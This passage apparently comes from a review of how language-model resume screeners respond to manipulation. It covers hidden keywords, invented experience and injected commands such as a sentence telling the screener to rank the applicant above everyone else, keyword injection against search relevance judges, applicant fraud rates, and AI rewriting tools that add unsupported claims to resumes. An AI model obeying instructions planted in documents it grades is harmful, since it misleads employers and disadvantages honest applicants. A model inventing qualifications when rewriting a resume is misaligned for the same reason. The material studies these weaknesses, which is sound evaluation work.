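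Adding keywords had the lowest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. GPT-4o mini upgraded 6.6% of applicants when the researchers added keywords and 40.0% when they added invented experience. Invented experience also did better than keywords in every other setting. Models seem to rate a skill higher when it is listed as part of a job. But the invented experience also included the keywords and the claim to meet every requirement, so the fictional job may not explain the whole difference.

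The models also received the formatting code that hid the text, including labels that described the skills as hidden. A screener that extracts only the words from a PDF would not pass most of these clues to the model. Hidden keywords might therefore work better in practice than in this experiment.

Comparisons between models also need caution, because some models had less room to upgrade applicants. In a larger sample of 463 unaltered pairs, the DeepSeek model gave 34.1% of applicants the top grade, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it to 1.3%.

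Text at the end of a resume had the highest success rate in only four of Mu and colleagues' 12 settings, while text in fields such as the name and current position had the highest in six. These results don't support their conclusion that the end of the resume is consistently the most effective place. The success rates are averages across all four kinds of text, so the best place for keywords alone is unknown.

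### Could chance or extra length explain the upgrades?

The researchers ran the models at their default temperatures and do not report grading any unaltered resume twice, so some of the upgrades could be random variation. To bound how many, suppose a model gives a resume the three grades with probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ on every run. Two runs agree with probability *p*₀² + *p*₁² + *p*₂², which is at least 1/3. When they disagree, the second grade is as likely to be higher as lower. The chance that an unaltered resume gets a higher grade the second time is therefore at most (1 − 1/3) / 2, or about 33%.

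Outside the two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning, the success rates for keywords range from 6.6% to 22.5%, all below this limit, so random variation could account for all of those upgrades. It can't explain the advantage of invented experience, because chance affects all four kinds of text alike. If keywords did no harm on GPT-4o mini, chance explains at most about 7 of the 40 percentage points for invented experience there.

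The rates above 80% for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini are far too high to be chance, so either the added text caused them or the runs with and without it differed in some other way. It is less clear which features of the text mattered. Four very different additions all worked, as they would if a model with little reasoning upgraded almost any resume that contained something extra. The experiment could have tested this by adding a harmless sentence of the same length, but it did not.

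GPT-5 must have given the top grade to almost none of the unaltered resumes, because a resume already at the top could not be among the 99.6% that rose when invented experience was added. This strict grading left nearly every resume room to rise, and some may have needed only a slight improvement to do so.

Mu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's models are vulnerable to hidden keywords because their safety training rewards helpful answers as long as the output is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 mini upgraded 93.7% of applicants with hidden keywords at minimal reasoning and only 9.1% at high reasoning. An employer that chooses minimal reasoning to save money could get a much less reliable screener from the same model.

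Research on search engines gives some reason to think that length itself affects scores. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked four small models to grade how well passages answered search queries, then had another model shorten or expand the passages without changing their meaning. Shorter versions got lower grades. Expansion raised the grades of passages that had started low, but lowered some that had started high. One of the four models was Qwen3 8B, which also appears in the table above, so part of its response to hidden text may be due to the added length.

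All the success rates measure a change from the model's own earlier grade, which could have been wrong. As a check, three people with experience hiring for software and machine-learning jobs graded 61 of the pairs. All three agreed on only 20, and in 19 of those they rejected the applicant. The models put 5.3% of these rejected applicants in one of the two higher grades without added text, and 42.2% with it.

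That is a large effect on people who plainly did not fit the job, but it comes from 19 pairs. It also averages all the models and all four kinds of text, so it does not show what keywords alone would do. The two GPT-5 settings with minimal reasoning strongly affect averages like this one. For the full set of applicants, the mean of all the figures in the table is 41% with those two settings and 31% without them.

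### Keywords in plain sight

Applicants can do most keyword stuffing in the visible text of a resume, where a recruiter may see it too. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) tested this on 13 versions of eight chatbots that were free to the public in mid-2025. Webster wrote two resumes for people with careers in the service industry and no finance experience. One was polished and ordinary, while the other was full of finance terms in contexts that made no sense, such as overhearing other people talk about working capital. Each chatbot acted as a recruiter for a finance director's job and scored both resumes out of 100, three times each.

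Keyword stuffing raised the score little or not at all with most of the chatbots. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave both resumes a 10. Five others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and both versions of DeepSeek, gave the ordinary resume 10 and the stuffed one 15. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 10 to 30, and the faster version of Microsoft's Copilot from 25 to 45. The stuffing worked on two chatbots, raising the score from 15 to 92 with Grok 3 and from 10 to 89.5 with the reasoning version of Mistral's Le Chat. Random variation can't explain those two jumps, because the scores for each resume hardly changed between runs.

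In another of Webster's tests, for a job as a human-resources manager, Grok gave 92 to a human-resources resume, 92 to a banking team manager's and 89 to a finance manager's. GPT-4o gave the same three resumes 83, 61 and 24. Grok's scores seem to have depended on the vocabulary of corporate work, whether or not the work was relevant. That would help to explain why a resume from the service industry scored badly until it contained the right words.

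More reasoning did not reliably protect against stuffing. Copilot's slower, reasoning version scored the stuffed resume 15, compared with 45 from its faster version. But Le Chat's faster version scored it 25, lower than its reasoning version did.

The test used only one pair of resumes, and the stuffed one was so absurd that GPT-4o described it as satire. A real applicant would more likely put the terms in a normal-looking skills list. Neither applicant had a realistic chance of an interview, even with a rise from 10 to 15. Five extra points could be enough for someone just below the cut-off, such as the purchasing assistant, but Webster's results don't show whether stuffing would add them.

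A higher score is also less clearly a mistake in such a case. A careful reader would ignore the finance terms in Webster's resume because they were not presented as skills, but an applicant who puts "SQL" in a skills list is making a claim, if a weak one. A screener that gives it a little credit is accepting the applicant's claim, as many recruiters would. Extra credit for the fifth mention of SQL is harder to defend.

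### Evidence from search engines

Researchers who build search engines increasingly use language models to judge whether a passage answers a query. The task resembles resume screening, with the query in place of the job description. Several groups have tested whether adding the query's words to a bad passage raises its grade.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) first examined cases where models and human judges disagreed. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly accepted contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it rightly rejected. To test whether the words caused the errors, the researchers inserted queries into passages of 100 random words. With brief instructions, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these nonsense passages as perfectly relevant, the top grade. Longer instructions reduced the problem, and the newer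 GPT-4o resisted the nonsense passages well.

The researchers also inserted queries into real passages that both the model and human judges had found irrelevant. GPT-4 made more errors on these, but it usually raised the passage by only one grade. Coherent text on a related subject was apparently harder for the model to recognize as irrelevant than nonsense was. A tidy but irrelevant resume resembles these passages more than it resembles nonsense, so small, frequent errors may concern employers more than large ones.

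Alaofi and colleagues found that models given the brief instructions agreed well with human judges by the usual measures, but were much easier to fool with added words. An employer that tests a screener only on ordinary resumes could miss this weakness. The researchers also note that matching words influenced human judges in earlier studies, so replacing the software with people would not remove the effect entirely.

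Not every test has found an effect from added keywords. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserted queries and keywords had little or no effect on two language-model judges, although inserted sentences badly misled them.

More recent models still respond to added query words. In *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment*, Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) measured how often two open models rated passages more highly than human judges had. Inserting the query in English raised the rate from 22% to 27% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 26% to 38% for Qwen3-32B. Inserting translations of the query into seven other languages, including Arabic and Vietnamese, raised it by 3 to 10 percentage points. The models must therefore respond partly to the meaning of the added words, not just to matching text. A resume stuffed with synonyms or translated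 job terms might also gain, even if it contained none of the advert's exact terms.

Inserted commands had a larger effect than the query in English, raising the rates to 69% and 54%. This agrees with the resume experiment by Mu and colleagues, in which commands beat keywords in 10 of 12 settings. Alaofi and colleagues found the opposite for most of their older models, but their "command" was only a polite claim that the passage contained the answer, so the wording may explain the difference.

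A model's confidence helps little in spotting these errors. Yu and colleagues compared the probabilities that their four small models assigned to their own grades and found almost no difference between right and wrong answers. Gemma 3 4B, for example, averaged 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one. An employer could not rely on finding stuffed resumes by checking the cases where the model was unsure.

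Yu and colleagues also tested wording separately from meaning by putting one of three sentences at the start of an irrelevant passage. One sentence answered the query without using any of its words, one used the words without answering the query, and one repeated the query. They found that the models could be highly sensitive to surface wording. The same design would work for resumes. For the data-analyst job, one version could describe pulling weekly figures from a database without naming SQL, and another could name SQL without describing any work. A higher score for the second version would show that the screener gives more weight to the keyword than to the experience.

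## Exaggerated and invented credentials: what a screener can and cannot tell from the text

An applicant who lists SQL without knowing it can also invent a detailed account of using it at work. A screener that looks for experience behind every skill will then find that account. Language models may get better at ignoring bare keywords, but invented experience is harder to detect because the text may contain no sign that it is false.

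### Identical text gets identical scores

Suppose the purchasing assistant invents four years as a data analyst, and someone who really spent four years in that job sends a resume with the same wording. Let *J* be the job description, *R* the resume and *f* the screener:

score = *f*(*J*, *R*)

*J* and *R* are the same for both applicants, so the score is too. If the model's answers vary between runs, one applicant may score higher, but only by chance. A more capable model would not help, because the applicants differ in what they did and the screener receives no information about that.

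The same reasoning gives the value of a single false claim. If *q* is a line claiming one more qualification, adding it changes the score by

gain = *f*(*J*, *R* + *q*) − *f*(*J*, *R*)

and the gain does not depend on whether *q* is true. High criterion validity requires this gain to be positive, so a screener that reliably rewards stated qualifications rewards invented ones just as reliably. This fits the success of the fictional jobs that Mu and colleagues added to resumes.

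An employer could reduce the gain from exaggeration by giving less credit for each claim, but honest applicants would lose the same credit. Some models already ignore certain claims. Castleman and colleagues describe two resumes for a customer solutions engineer that differ only by a phrase about technical curiosity and keeping up with industry trends. Six of the nine models declined to choose between them, which counted as an error. Many recruiters would do the same, since anyone can write such a phrase. But if a screener also ignored claimed skills such as SQL, it would have little basis for comparing applicants.

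### What can give a false claim away

The argument applies only when a true resume and a false one have the same wording. False accounts often differ from true ones, and a screener can use the differences.

Exaggeration is easiest to detect when a resume contradicts itself, such as when the summary claims four years' experience but the job dates cover two. Ordinary code can add up the dates once a parser has extracted them. But the contradiction may be an honest mistake, or the parser may have created it by misreading a two-column page. The check also misses careful liars, who make the dates agree before applying.

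Other claims, such as ten years' experience with software released six years ago, conflict with public facts. A language model may have learned the release date in training, but it is very unlikely to have learned what a particular purchasing assistant did at work in 2024.

Vague claims are a weaker sign of deception. In *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception*, Henle, Dineen and Duffy (2017) drew up 47 questionnaire statements describing ways to mislead recruiters. One was keeping information vague so that nobody could easily verify it. But some honest applicants also write vaguely, sometimes because they can't discuss a former employer's business. Detail is also poor evidence of truth now that a language model can supply plausible detail about an invented job in seconds.

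If two applicants' resumes are consistent, plausible and equally detailed, the employer needs other information to tell them apart, such as a reference, a certificate register or a short test.

### Forms of inflation and the traces they leave

Some kinds of false claim are much easier to check than others.

| What the applicant inflates | The purchasing assistant's version | What might look wrong in the text | Who could confirm the truth |
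|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | Two years become four | Job dates that add up to two | The employer |
| Job title | "Assistant" becomes "analyst" | Duties that do not fit the title | The employer |
| Level of skill | Basic SQL becomes advanced SQL | A job history with only simple tasks | Nobody, without a test |
| Team size | Helping one colleague becomes leading a team of five | A large team under a junior title | Former colleagues |
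| Results | A report that saved some time becomes a 30% cut in costs | A figure too large for the job | Perhaps nobody |
| Employer | A job at a company that never existed | Dates that overlap with another full-time job | Company and payroll records |
| Certificate | A course the applicant never took | A date before the course began | The body that issues it |

Someone other than the applicant usually has a record of dates, titles, employers and certificates, but not of the applicant's level of skill or share of the credit for a project. Henle and colleagues note that employers often have to accept claims about involvement in a project at face value, and that an employer who verifies only degrees will miss everything else. An applicant who wants a higher score at little risk therefore does better to exaggerate their skill or contribution than to invent a degree.

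Henle and colleagues divide resume fraud into fabrication, embellishment (their word for credential exaggeration) and omission, such as leaving out a job from which the applicant was fired for misconduct. Omission leaves at most a gap in the dates, which an applicant can hide by extending the listed dates of the jobs on either side.

The difference between exaggeration and fabrication is unclear even to people who have the definitions. When the researchers asked 120 business students to rate how well each of the 47 statements fitted each category, four statements did not clearly fit the category the researchers had chosen. One of the four described distorting one's qualifications to match the job's requirements, which a screener gives applicants a reason to do.

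### What a claim is worth

A claim can still be useful when some applicants who make it are lying. Suppose 1,000 people apply for the data-analyst job, 300 of them know SQL, and all 300 list it. If 20% of the other 700 also list it, there are 140 false claims and 300 true ones, so the probability that someone who lists SQL knows it is 300/440, or 0.68. If 60% of the other 700 list it, there are 420 false claims, and the probability falls to 300/720, or 0.42.

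In general, let *h* be the share of applicants who have a skill and *c* the share of the rest who claim it anyway. If everyone with the skill claims it, then

probability that a claimant has the skill = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *c*)

The table gives this probability for a rare skill, for the SQL example and for a common skill.

| Share of those without the skill who claim it | 5% have it | 30% have it | 70% have it |
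|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| All | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the bottom row, the claim is worthless because applicants who make it are no more likely to have the skill than applicants in general. False claims mislead employers most when the skill is rare, unless people are less willing to lie about rare skills. If one applicant in 20 has a skill and a fifth of the others claim it, about four claims in five are false.

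False claims also hurt honest applicants. Suppose knowing SQL deserves 10 points and 30% of applicants know it. If the employer cannot tell true claims from false ones, a claim deserves 6.8 points on average when 20% of the applicants who don't know SQL lie, and 4.2 when 60% do. A screener that gives every claimant the full 10 points overrates them as a group, while one that applies the discount underrates each person who told the truth.

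The formula also assumes that no one omits a skill out of modesty or forgetfulness. If a fifth of the people who know SQL leave it out, and 20% of those who don't know it still claim it, the probability that a claimant knows SQL drops from 0.68 to 0.63. About 10% of the applicants who don't list SQL would know it, and a strict keyword filter would reject them all.

### How often applicants admit to it

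The formula needs a value for *c*, but research on resume fraud gives only a rough one. Henle and colleagues asked three groups of Americans how far they had deliberately misled recruiters in their current or latest job search. The first two groups were 194 and 176 business students, and the third was 262 working adults who had found their job within the past six months. They answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The table shows the share of each group who admitted to each kind of fraud to at least some extent.

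| Type of fraud | First student group | Second student group | Working adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 27% | 31% | 34% |
| Embellishment | 73% | 76% | 66% |
| Omission | 63% | 59% | 62% |

These shares are large, but the amounts people admitted to were small. The working adults averaged 2.17 for embellishment and 1.57 for fabrication, on a scale where 1 means none. Most of the 66% had probably exaggerated only a little. A screener might give them a few extra points or none, depending on which line they exaggerated.

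The true rates could be higher. The student surveys were anonymous, but people who tend to give socially acceptable answers reported less fabrication and embellishment, so some may have been hiding it. The samples are also narrow. They include only business students and people who take paid surveys online. The figures are shares of job seekers, not of claims. A person who lied about one skill out of 15 counts the same as one who invented a career, so *c* for any single skill should be well below 34%.

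Among the working adults, people who admitted to more fabrication rated their own job performance lower (a correlation of −0.40) and reported more misconduct at work. Embellishment had weaker links to these outcomes, and the links disappeared once Henle and colleagues took fabrication and dishonesty in interviews into account. This does not show that embellishment is harmless, because the data cannot clearly separate it from fabrication. People who admitted to more of one tended to admit to more of the other (a correlation of 0.75). All the answers also came from the same questionnaire, so people willing to admit to lying on a resume may have been more willing to admit to other things.

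### Asking about skills that do not exist

Employers can detect false claims without a confession by asking about something that does not exist, because anyone who claims experience of it is wrong. Henle and colleagues retell an early case from the 1990s, when the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician who could use a "Sontag connector", a device that does not exist. The authority received 170 resumes that claimed familiarity with it, and 55 applicants said they had a licence or certificate to operate it. We can't calculate a rate of false claims from this case without knowing how many electricians saw the advert and did not apply, though the story is often told as proof that applicants lie.

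The best evidence comes from a much larger test with real applicants. *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2009) studied 17,368 candidates for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. The candidates filled in an 88-item questionnaire about their background, which included three questions about an invented form, an invented budgeting technique and an invented method of avoiding conflict. 24% of the candidates claimed experience of at least one, even though the employer had warned that it might verify their answers and could refuse to hire anyone who lied.

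The candidates also took multiple-choice tests of job knowledge and verbal ability. In the table, every score has an average of about 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The questionnaire scores exclude the invented items.

| Invented items claimed | Candidates | Background questionnaire | Job knowledge test | Verbal ability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13,212 | 98.9 | 100.9 | 101.1 |
| One | 2,830 | 102.3 | 97.8 | 97.6 |
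| Two | 1,217 | 105.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Three | 109 | 108.2 | 89.4 | 83.6 |

People who claimed more invented experience did better on the questionnaire, which relied on their own claims, and worse on the two measures that did not. A screener that reads only a resume also relies on applicants' claims. If this employer had ranked candidates by the questionnaire alone, the people who claimed all three invented items would on average have ranked highest, although they knew the least about the job.

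Some of the 24% may have been confused rather than dishonest. Someone with low verbal ability could misread a question, and a candidate might think that any sensible way of avoiding arguments was the method meant. Levashina and colleagues argue that most of the false answers were deliberate. They looked at 50 candidates who said they used the budgeting technique often or very often and were then asked to explain how. Of these, 44% left the space blank, although they had filled in the other explanations on the same page. Another 14% indicated that they did not know the technique.

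The rate of false claims varied across the three items. Only 2% of candidates said they had used the form, which the question identified by number, while 9% made a false claim about the technique and 21% about the conflict method, which was the hardest to check. This fits the idea that applicants lie where nobody can catch them, but the questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the technique question asked for an explanation.

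These rates can stand in for *c* in the formula. If 30% of applicants have a real skill and the others falsely claim it at the rates for the three invented items, the probability that a claimant has the skill is 0.96, 0.83 or 0.67. On these numbers, claims about specific, checkable experience deserve a good deal of trust, much more than claims about soft or general methods. The 20% in the SQL example is close to the highest of the three rates. Employers should be wary of applying any of these rates to a real skill, since people may lie more readily about something they have heard of.

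False claims also tend to come from the same people. If candidates had claimed each of the three invented items independently, about 2.4% would have claimed two or more, but about 8% did. An employer who catches one false claim therefore has reason to doubt the applicant's other claims, and should not treat ten impressive claims from one applicant as ten independent pieces of evidence.

More capable candidates claimed invented experience less often, but among those who did claim it, the more capable tended to score higher on the questionnaire. The correlation between job knowledge and questionnaire score was 0.17 for candidates who claimed nothing invented and 0.40 for those who claimed all three invented items. Capable liars seem to choose their claims better. They are also the most likely to notice inconsistent dates in their applications, so checks for contradictions will tend to catch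 less capable liars.

### False claims follow the job description

Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues (2019), in *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)*, tested whether people falsely claim more knowledge when it is relevant to a job. They gave 252 participants lists of real and invented terms and asked how well they knew each one. One set of lists was relevant to a graduate job as an accounts clerk and the other was not. Everyone answered twice, once honestly and once as if applying for the job.

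The researchers measured exaggeration with an index that rises when someone claims to know both real and invented terms. Participants exaggerated more when answering as applicants, by 0.75 standard deviations on the lists of relevant knowledge and 0.43 on the lists of irrelevant knowledge.

Screeners give the most credit for the skills in the job description. Applicants can read the same description, so false claims will be most common where they raise the score most. A rate of lying measured across whole resumes would then understate the rate for the few lines that decide the score.

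The participants in that experiment were only imagining a job. Dunlop and colleagues studied 519 real firefighter applicants in Western Australia, using a list of firefighting terms that included invented ones. Applicants who exaggerated more also gave more flattering answers about themselves elsewhere, and interviewers saw more self-promotion and ingratiation from them. The correlations were all 0.25 or less, so a list of invented terms would be a poor way to decide whether any one applicant was honest.

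### Checking claims against records

Medicine is a rare case where researchers can check applicants' claims, because doctors in the United States list their research when they apply for specialist training, and published papers leave a public record. *The Outcomes of “Submitted” Publications From Applicants to Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Programs* covers 1,636 papers that applicants had described as submitted to a journal. The researchers could not verify 565 (34.5%).

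That rate doesn't measure lying, because an honest applicant's submitted paper may never appear if a journal rejects it or the authors give up on it. In 21.2% of the unverified cases (about 120 papers, or 7% of all those submitted), the paper existed but the applicant had listed its authors wrongly. Even in these cases, the authors may have changed the list before publication.

Reported rates of misrepresentation depend on what researchers count. *Research Verification in the Application Review Process for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency* reports that three earlier studies counted only false authorship, nonexistent articles and claims to a higher place in the author list. Ernst, Baratz and Fowler (2023), in *Characterization of Unpublished Manuscripts by Applicants to an Orthopedic Hand Surgery Fellowship*, looked at a milder practice, listing submitted papers under the heading "Publications".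 Alwani, Sandelski and colleagues (2020), in *Low Misrepresentation Rates of Scholarly Work*, examined 321 applications in ear, nose and throat surgery and, as their title indicates, found little misrepresentation. Doctors applying to a small specialty also know that a reader can look up their papers, so none of these rates probably applies to a claim of "advanced SQL".

Surveys in the business press are weaker evidence. CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey* reports that one in five US workers lied on a resume in the past year. The share was 29.3% for millennials and 3.7% for baby boomers, who may have had less reason to write a resume. Only 6% of millennials admitted to claiming experience or qualifications they did not have. A law firm's guide, Fisher Phillips' *Become a Resume Lie Detector* (2012), collects estimates ranging from 30% of applicants lying to 80% of resumes being at least "misleading".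 These figures mix changed dates, inflated job titles and invented degrees, so they cannot be used to estimate *c*.

### Do language models notice inflated claims?

Very few studies directly test whether a screener can detect exaggerated or invented credentials. *Reading Between the Lines* (Cohen, Shani and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers had language models write three versions of each artificial resume: a plain one, a modest one and one that overstated the person's seniority. They added real resumes from a website and asked several models to classify people as junior, mid-level or senior.

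GPT-4, given only instructions, was right 78.6% of the time. A simple statistical model based on weighted word counts did slightly better, at 81.2%. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model that Cohen and colleagues had trained on resumes from the same collection, did best, at 90.6%. They conclude that language models can detect subtle signs of self-promotion.

The results don't really support this. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for the overstated resumes, so the models could have done badly on them and well on the rest. The researchers also write that the facts stay the same across the three versions, but their sample instructions for the overstated version call for inflated job titles and longer periods of employment, which changes the facts. If a real lead engineer's resume had the same text as an inflated one, no classifier could get both right.

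A trained model can still score well on such a test by learning how the writing model exaggerates. The sample instructions called for phrases about leading teams and driving major initiatives, and a model trained on enough of these phrases can learn to treat them as signs of an inflated resume. But real applicants exaggerate in many styles, and many real leaders use the same phrases to describe their work.

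A better test would raise one claim in steps. Researchers could change the purchasing assistant's two years to three, four and six, keep everything else the same, and record the score each time. That would show how much each false year adds to the score, but a rising score would not by itself be a mistake, because a real extra year should raise it too.

To find out whether the screener checks anything, the researchers would need two versions of each step, one in which the job dates match the inflated total and one in which they still add up to two years. A screener that gave both versions the same score would be accepting the summary without comparing it with the dates. Employers could run this test on their own systems in an afternoon, and they would learn more from it than from a general accuracy figure.

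### False claims from writing tools

Some applicants send false claims they did not write. Many tools now use a language model to rewrite a resume for a particular job, and the model may add experience the applicant lacks.

Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, measured how often a language model adds unsupported claims when it improves a resume. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote ten artificial resumes for two job descriptions each, three times per job, with instructions that neither encouraged nor forbade additions. Of the 60 rewritten resumes, 58 contained at least one claim with no support in the original, and the average was 6.8. More than half of these claims were new. Others enlarged a role or dropped a limiting word, as changing "basic SQL" to "SQL" would do. The original resumes had no names, and in six cases the model invented identity details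 such as a name.

Every job description also contained a trap, a plausible requirement that the candidate did not meet. In a second set of 60 rewrites with the same instructions, the model implied that the candidate met the requirement in 47% of the cases Takano could measure. It did this most often when the requirement was close to something the candidate had done. For instance, it turned marketing experience into employer-branding strategy. These additions are the most likely to raise a screener's score because they directly address a requirement in the job description.

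Takano then tried two remedies. Strict instructions to add nothing cut the average from 6.8 unsupported claims to 0.9, but half the resumes still had at least one. Takano also corrected the rewrites by hand against a list of each candidate's facts. This fixed every invented identity but only a little over half of the new claims and dropped qualifiers. Applicants know their own history better than a reviewer does, but they may read less carefully and have a reason to leave a flattering line in.

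A newer model, Claude Fable 5, produced unsupported claims in 18 of 20 rewrites without the strict instructions. But it failed only about 10% of the traps, a figure based on 19 cases. This may mean that newer models are better at avoiding the most damaging additions.

Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, counted the unsupported claims. Takano checked 20 of the resumes by hand and agreed with the model on 17 about whether they contained any such claim. The other three involved only borderline embellishments. The exact averages are therefore uncertain, but that error rate could not account for a count of 58 resumes out of 60. An unsupported claim may also be true, since a real applicant may have skills that the old resume left out, and a rewriting tool could happen to add one of them.

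Gemini also rated how well each rewritten resume matched the job, from 1 to 5. Resumes from the unrestricted tool averaged 4.88, and those from the tool with strict instructions averaged 4.55. Takano attributes part of the difference to the invented qualifications. If that is right, one language model gave higher ratings because of claims that another had made up, with no dishonest person involved. But the gap is small, and the strict instructions may also have made the resumes state true claims more cautiously.

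People who change careers may be most at risk of having a model alter their experience. Four of Takano's ten candidates had two specialties, and the model altered their roles and responsibilities more often when the specialties were further apart. Over 12 rewrites per candidate, the count rose from 12 alterations for a designer who also built websites to 36 for a German lawyer who also worked in localization. There was only one candidate at each distance, so this could be a coincidence. But the purchasing assistant who wants to be a data analyst is in the same position, since a tool can easily describe work that was only close to the data as work on the data.

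Other tests have found similar additions. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared their resume-improvement tool with GPT-4o on ten artificial resumes for a web-development job. They told GPT-4o to add nothing that was not in the original. In each of the three resumes that the paper compares in its main text, GPT-4o added the programming language TypeScript and the software libraries Redux and Axios. The researchers had counted all three as missing from the original resumes.

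Jagadeesh and colleagues write that their own tool reused none of the missing terms, but their table shows that it added Redux to one of the three resumes and Axios to another. A developer might reasonably have used either without mentioning it, but the tool could not verify this. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce such errors, uses job descriptions designed to provoke them, including one that asks for experience with two competing cloud services.

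Writing tools can raise the rate of false claims even if nobody means to lie. Suppose half the applicants who do not know SQL use a tool that adds a missing requirement 47% of the time, and submit the result uncorrected. About 23% of those without the skill would then claim it. If everyone else is honest and 30% of all applicants know SQL, the probability that a claimant knows it is 0.65. With the strict instructions, Takano's tool added the missing requirement in 5% of the traps, which would raise that probability to 0.94.

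## Self-praise, polished wording and machine-written text

Writing tools can also make a resume read better without adding anything false. Applicants can do something similar themselves, for example by calling themselves outstanding. Neither makes an applicant better qualified, so under Castleman and colleagues' indifference axiom neither should change the score. Language models often violate this axiom, to a degree that depends on the model, the added text and the other applicants.

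### Why empty text can change a score

Language models learn from human writing, in which people tend to write with confidence about good work and with doubt about poor work. The models have probably picked up this association, and an applicant can exploit it by writing in a more confident tone.

The effect of persuasive wording is easier to isolate in mathematics, because a solution is right or wrong however its author describes it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models several hundred deliberately faulty solutions to score from 0 to 5, with and without a persuasive sentence. They report detailed results for four models on six sets of problems. A sentence suggesting that the judge had approved similar work before raised the average score in 22 of these 24 combinations, by up to 8%. Flattery raised it in 16 and pleas for pity in only 7. If a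 sentence had no effect, the average would rise by chance in about 12, so the evidence for flattery is weak, and pleas for pity may have lowered scores. Most of the increases were small, such as from 3.57 to 3.63.

Tone made a bigger difference in a test with job interviews. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 interview questions, one confident and one hedged with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". Across seven models, the confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61. The researchers describe the hedged ratings as 25.6% lower, but the drop from 3.28 to 2.61 is about 20%.

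An applicant's stated attitude to AI can also affect screening. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the opening paragraph of 566 real resumes to express different attitudes to AI. One version stressed checking AI output and leaving decisions to people, while another did not mention AI. Claude 4.5 Sonnet preferred the version that did not mention AI by 62 percentage points, Gemini 3 Flash by 58, and GPT-4o mini by only 9. Many employers would consider the cautious attitude sensible, so it is hard to see why it should hurt an applicant's chances so much. Mao and colleagues also found that real differences in qualifications limited these effects when the models compared different people.

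### One added sentence among ten applicants

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single sentence can move a resume up a ranking. Each pool contained ten artificial resumes for an IT support job that required five years' experience. In equal pools, all applicants had the same experience, either five years or ten. In mixed pools, half had five years and half had ten.

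The researchers added one of two sentences to a resume. One praised the applicant in general terms, and the other told the screener to place the applicant above everyone else. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the pools over 100 rounds, with the resumes shuffled each round. The table gives the average rank gain, with the attack success rate in brackets. The equal pool shown is the one with five years' experience; the ten-year pool gave similar results.

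| Who added the sentence | Model | Praise | Instruction | Largest possible average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone in an equal pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 4.5 |
| Anyone in an equal pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) | 4.5 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | About 2 |
| Ten years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) | About 2 |
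| Five years' experience, mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | About 7 |
| Five years' experience, mixed pool | GPT-4o mini | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) | About 7 |

The last column matters because nobody can rise above first place. The average of places 1 to 10 is 5.5, so the average gain in an equal pool cannot exceed 4.5. With DeepSeek-V3.2, adding either sentence produced more than 90% of that gain. The success rate cannot exceed 90%, because one applicant in ten is already first, so 86% is close to the maximum. In a mixed pool, a screener that ranks by experience initially puts the stronger applicants in places 1 to 5, which average 3, and the weaker ones in places 6 to 10, which average 8. The largest possible average gains are then 2 and 7.

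One pair of figures looks wrong. For praise in an equal pool, GPT-4o mini has an average gain of 0.638 places and a success rate of 7.4%. Both can be true only if successful applicants gained at least 8.6 places on average, when the most anyone can gain is nine, by moving from last place to first. The paper's appendix also labels two simple differences between groups as *t* statistics, so there may be other errors.

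### Do differences in quality blunt the manipulation?

In their abstract, Baxi and colleagues conclude that manipulation works less well on average when applicants differ in quality, and that weaker applicants "occasionally" outrank stronger ones. Their tables support the first claim in three of four cases. Averaged over stronger and weaker applicants, the gain from praise with DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 4.2 places in the equal pool to 2.2 in the mixed pool, where applicants' experience differed. With GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.6 to almost nothing, and the gain from an instruction fell from 2.4 to 1.8. The exception was the gain from an instruction with DeepSeek-V3.2, which was 4.1 places in the equal pool and 4.2 in the mixed one.

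The weaker applicants' gain of 6.5 places is also inconsistent with "occasionally". Nobody can finish above first, and these applicants' average start cannot have been below eighth, so they must have started between 7.5 and 8.0 on average and finished between 1.0 and 1.5. The stronger applicants started between 3.0 and 3.5, gained 2.0 places and finished in almost exactly the same range. Once an applicant had added the instruction, five more years of experience made little or no difference to the result.

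These averages also limit how often the trick can have failed. If the average finish was 1.5 or better, at most about one finish in ten was outside the top five. Any weaker applicant in the top five must be ahead of at least one of the five stronger applicants, so weaker applicants who used the instruction outranked someone with twice their experience at least about 90% of the time.

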